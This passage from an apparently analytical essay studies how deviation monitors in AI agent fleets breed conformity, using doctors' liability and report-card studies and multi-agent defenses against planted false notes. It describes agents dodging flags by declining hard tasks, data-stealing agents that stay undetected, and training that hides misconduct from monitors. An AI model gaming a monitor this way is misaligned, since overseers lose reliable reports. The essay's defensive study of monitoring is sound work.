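where k is the starting weight. This has a positive solution only if k is 1/4 or less, in which case at least half the original spread survives. A real fleet wouldn't collapse so neatly, because chance adds a spread of about 2.8 tasks that no agent can remove by conforming. But the calculation does suggest that a mild penalty can be fairly harmless while a moderate one, with limits that keep tightening, removes most of the honest variety in a fleet.

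### Doctors under a national standard

American courts judge a doctor accused of malpractice partly by what other doctors customarily do. Many states once used local custom as the standard and later switched to national custom. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) uses these changes to study how the legal standard affects practice. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures shrank by 30% to 50%. In the model, that corresponds to a k between 0.4 and 1.

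Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2024), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found a similar convergence in counties' surgery rates, especially in rural counties. Some of the change may have come from selection, since a national standard can change which doctors want to work in a region. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* reports that after regions switched to one, surgeons' share of practicing doctors rose by about 2% where surgery had been uncommon. An operator who sees a fleet of agents converge has the same difficulty telling whether individual agents changed or were replaced.

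Neither result shows whether patients were better off, because a state moving toward the national rate might be giving up either good or bad local habits.

### Letters that reduced prescribing

The evidence about patients is limited to one drug, quetiapine. Doctors often prescribe this antipsychotic to people with dementia to reduce agitation, although it isn't approved for that use and can cause serious harm. In 2015 Medicare selected 5,055 primary care doctors, roughly the top 5% of prescribers, and sent a random half of them three letters warning that their prescribing was high compared with their peers and that Medicare was reviewing it. The other half got letters about an unrelated regulation.

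*Effect of Peer Comparison Letters for High-Volume Primary Care Prescribers of Quetiapine in Older and Disabled Adults* (Sacarny, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) found that the warned doctors prescribed about 11% fewer days of quetiapine over nine months. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) followed these doctors' patients with dementia until the end of 2018. Quetiapine use fell by 6.7% among patients in nursing homes and 14.8% among those living elsewhere. The researchers detected no switch to other antipsychotics and no harm to health. For agitated behavior in nursing homes, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.8, so a large undetected harm is unlikely.

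This is about the strongest case for peer pressure, because the doctors were assigned at random and somebody checked on the patients. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison, since a doctor may care more about a government review than about colleagues' habits. Peer comparison also doesn't reliably change behavior. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of earlier research, found that it improved prescribing in four of seven randomized trials, and in one of those four only when combined with another measure.

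### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can usually see more of a patient's condition than any database records. A surgeon could so improve their figures by turning away patients who looked sicker than their records showed. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of these report cards they accepted only healthier patients.

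Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this with Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care patients had needed in the year before treatment. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier relative to bypass patients in the rest of the country. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily choose because they arrive as emergencies, did not become healthier. So the surgeons had probably changed whom they operated on.

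The average heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%. The report cards' one good effect was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run. The conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else changed heart care in those two states at the time.

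In the model's terms, the surgeons changed s, the action their cases called for, by changing which cases they took, without having to operate any differently. An agent could do the same by declining difficult tasks or passing them to a person. If agent C hands someone else the eight tasks that most obviously need outside files, its count falls to the fleet's average and the monitor stops flagging it.

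Peer comparison can do harm even when nobody games it. Reiff and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, ran a field experiment with 199 primary care doctors, some of whom were told how their preventive care compared with their colleagues'. The information didn't significantly improve their care, but it lowered their job satisfaction and increased burnout. The doctors apparently took it as a sign that their leaders didn't support them, and training the leaders to be supportive reduced the harm. Engineers who configure a fleet of agents are in a similar position to these doctors. An engineer who has to answer for every flag will probably rewrite an agent's instructions to avoid flags, which makes the agent conform even if it doesn't respond to the monitor.

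### When convergence is an improvement

Convergence helps when the norm is right and the cases are alike. The model can make this more exact. An agent's evidence s is partly a response to what its work really needs and partly error. Pulling the agent toward the average reduces its error but also suppresses its response to real differences in the work. If the average is right for the group as a whole, the best weight is

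k = variance of agents' errors / variance of their true needs

Suppose true needs vary with a standard deviation of 2 tasks, and agents misjudge their needs with a standard deviation of 4. With no pressure, the average squared error is 16. It falls to 5 at k = 1 and to 3.2 at the best weight, k = 4. If the two numbers are swapped, so that needs vary a lot and agents judge them well, the same penalty makes the error worse. The average squared error rises from 4 with no pressure to 5 at k = 1, and the best weight is only 0.25.

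An error in the norm spreads to every agent, including those that had been right. At k = 1, an average that is 6 tasks too high pulls each agent up by 3 tasks.

The quetiapine example comes close to meeting both conditions. The case for prescribing less came from research on the drug's harms, not from the average doctor's habits, and the letters went only to the doctors who prescribed the most. In the radiologist study, by contrast, doctors differed in skill, so a single target rate would have made the less skilled ones miss more pneumonia.

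Choosing the norm is hard even when most people agree on which way behavior should change. *Testing feedback message framing and comparators to address prescribing of high-risk medications* describes a plan to send Canadian nursing home doctors reports comparing their prescribing with that of other doctors. The researchers thought comparing doctors with the best 10% would change their behavior more than comparing them with the average. The agency that sent the reports worried that such a demanding target might lead doctors to stop drugs that some patients needed, so it accepted the best 25% instead.

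### Isolating or correcting an outlier

Two detectors for teams of AI agents automate the operator's response to a flagged agent. When BlindGuard flags an agent, it cuts the agent's links to the rest of the team in both directions. The other agents then revise their answers using only messages from unflagged agents.

Cutting links between agents limits the spread of false answers. In teams of 20 agents with no defense, Miao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 16% after the first round of discussion and 30% after the third. When BlindGuard cut links, the rate was 4% after the first round and 6% after the third.

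Isolation can also break a team whose members have different jobs. AcMAS therefore keeps a flagged agent at work but changes its internal activations. It replaces the agent's activation vector h with

h + λ(μ − h)

where μ is the average from benign runs, and the model then writes its answer again. The strength of the correction, λ, depends on the agent's distance from normal, δ:

λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

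with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. An agent at a distance of 0.15, just past the limit of 0.12, moves 13% of the way to the average. One at 0.35 or beyond moves all the way.

This is another form of the conformity model. An agent under a penalty of weight k chooses s + (k / (1 + k)) × (m − s), so λ corresponds to k / (1 + k), and a λ of 0.5 corresponds to k = 1. But AcMAS moves agents a larger fraction of the way to the average the further they are from it. An agent at a distance of 0.2 keeps about 65% of its difference from the average, but one at 0.3 keeps only 22%, so the agent that started further away can end up closer to the average.

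Xu and colleagues report that teams completed 97% of their tasks under attack with AcMAS, compared with 83% with G-Safeguard, which isolates agents as BlindGuard does. Completion here means only that the team produced a final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is more informative, and it also favors correction:

| Correct answers | Commonsense questions | Math problems | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
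| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defense | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| G-Safeguard (isolation) | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| BlindGuard (isolation) | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
| AcMAS (correction) | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

Some of this advantage comes from AcMAS's better detector. But when Xu and colleagues kept that detector and isolated the flagged agents instead of correcting them, completion of the multi-step questions fell from 98% to 68%. Five specialized agents worked on each of those questions in turn, and losing one often left the rest without the earlier work they needed.

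### A dissenter who is right

In these tests, the experimenters planted false information in the agents they attacked, so moving an outlier back toward normal was nearly always right. The team deciding whether to delete a customer's records is a harder case, because P, Q and R relied on outdated rules and only S, the outlier, had found the current ones.

If BlindGuard flags S and cuts its links, S keeps running but no other agent receives its messages. P, Q and R then never read the answer that would have corrected them, and they delete the records.

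AcMAS may do better because it initially compares S with benign runs instead of its teammates. Finding a document and reporting its contents is ordinary work, so AcMAS might not flag S at all. It is less clear what would happen if it did, and one of Xu and colleagues' examples gives a reason for concern. In that example, a team has to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, and an attacker has planted a note saying that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England. After the correction, the agent that read the note behaves normally again and the team gives the right answer, South Africa.

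The example doesn't explain how the agent recovers the right birthplace. Most likely, the model had learned it in training and the correction weakened the note's influence. But to the model, the company's current rules are also text that conflicts with what it would otherwise have said, so a correction that makes an agent disregard a false note could also make it disregard a true one. The questions in these tests mostly have answers that a model could know or work out for itself, so they are a poor guide to tasks where the agent has just learned something new.

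In the tests, AcMAS wrongly flagged about 5% of honest agents. In a fleet of 1,000 agents with 2 compromised, that rate would mean altering the activations of about 50 honest agents. Many of these would be just past the limit, and their activations would change only slightly, but those of an honest agent doing very unusual work would change a lot.

Before switching on either response, an operator can test for this by running 50 tasks in which three agents have an outdated document and one has the current version, then another 50 in which only one agent has the outdated document. Suppose isolation lowers the number of tasks the team gets right from 30 to 5 in the first set and raises it from 20 to 45 in the second. Isolation is then worthwhile only if outliers are wrong at least as often as they are right, or if their errors do more damage than the majority's, and most operators have measured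 neither the frequency nor the damage.

### Language models that follow the majority

S may conform to its peers even if no detector intervenes. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of reasoning problems that a model answers both alone and after seeing other agents' answers. In one version, the other agents all give the same wrong answer. In another, they first answer several questions correctly, giving the model a reason to trust them, and then all get one wrong. The models tended to conform, and the extent depended on the size of the majority and how long the agents had been interacting.

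Zhu and colleagues found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) that models conformed more when they were less certain of their own answers. This is often sensible, because an agent with weak evidence should give more weight to its peers' answers. But if the peers are copies of the same model, their agreement adds little evidence. The paper also found that models conformed less when the group included a devil's advocate. A detector that cuts off the only dissenter therefore removes a check on conformity among the remaining agents.

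Attacks on teams of agents show how far conformity can go. Xu and colleagues generally compromised no more than 40% of a team, yet without a defense its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 98.9% to 16.1%. In that case the honest agents weren't even following a majority. Attackers trying to persuade are more forceful than an agent that is merely mistaken, so ordinary disagreements probably do less damage. Still, it would be unwise to count an agent's agreement as independent support once it has read the others' answers. An operator who wants independent answers should record each agent's answer before it sees any others, and keep those first answers for the monitor.

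### Selecting agents that don't get flagged

Suppose the operator retires every agent more than 2 standard deviations from the average, in either direction, and replaces it with a copy of one of the remaining agents. If the differences between agents are lasting and roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation falls by about 12% in one round. This happens without any agent adapting, and the operator may not have intended to make the fleet more uniform.

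The same process can make a monitor useless. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents are misbehaving, and 6 of them open enough outside files to raise a flag while 4 steal data at an ordinary rate. The monitor's recall is 60%. The operator replaces the 6 with copies of agents from the rest of the fleet, which still includes the other 4. The next month, the monitor raises fewer flags, which would look like progress on a chart of monthly flags, but its recall is zero because it catches none of the remaining misbehavior.

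Training on flags does the same thing faster, because it adjusts a model directly toward behavior the monitor doesn't flag. Optimizing against any monitor can remove the visible signs of misconduct without stopping the misconduct.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

The most direct remedy is to keep flags out of training. An operator can still train on misbehavior that investigators have confirmed, but this gives up a lot of training data, since only about 11% of the fleet's flags are correct. Training against confirmed misbehavior also still favors the kinds the monitor can't detect, because the confirmed cases are ones it could. An operator who never trains on flags but always deploys the model version with the fewest is still selecting on them. Keeping one monitor out of both training and deployment decisions would at least provide a check on the others.

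Agents could also record their reasons for departing from the norm. S might write that it said no because the current rules forbid the deletion, and cite the version and paragraph. A reviewer can check that in a minute, and so can P, Q and R if the operator shares the note with them. The reason has to point to something outside the agent, because agents can easily produce persuasive explanations. While someone checks, the operator can postpone the deletion instead of silencing S. A false alarm then causes a delay, but the operator doesn't have to decide immediately who is right.

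If the operator scores results as well as similarity, an unusual agent can show that its method works. If agent C opens outside files in twice as many tasks as its peers, and reviewers find half as many errors in its work, the operator has a reason to leave it alone and perhaps to have other agents copy it. But good results don't prove good conduct, and the surgeons' report cards had a problem even though they scored results. Dranove and colleagues exposed it by looking at everyone who had had a heart attack, not only the patients surgeons had accepted. The equivalent for agents is to count results over all the tasks the company assigned, including those an agent declined or passed to a person. An agent that completes 95% of the tasks it accepts but accepts only 60% completes 57% of the tasks it was assigned.

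The operator should also track how varied the fleet is. The best way is to give all the agents the same set of test tasks every few months and record how much their methods differ and how many tasks they get right. If the methods become more alike while accuracy rises, the agents may be settling on a better method. If accuracy stays the same, the loss of variety has brought no benefit and has made the agents more likely to fail together.

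A control group would show whether the monitoring is narrowing the range of agents' behavior. The operator could pick 50 agents at random and attach no consequences to their ordinary deviation flags, while still stopping any agent that breaks an absolute rule such as the one on customer records. A standard deviation estimated from 50 agents is typically within about 10% of the true value, which is precise enough to tell 4 tasks from 2. If the control group's standard deviation stays at 4 while the rest of the fleet's falls to 2, the monitoring is the cause. The operator can then set the limits from the control group, so that an agent with an honest need for 16 outside files still scores 2 instead of 4.
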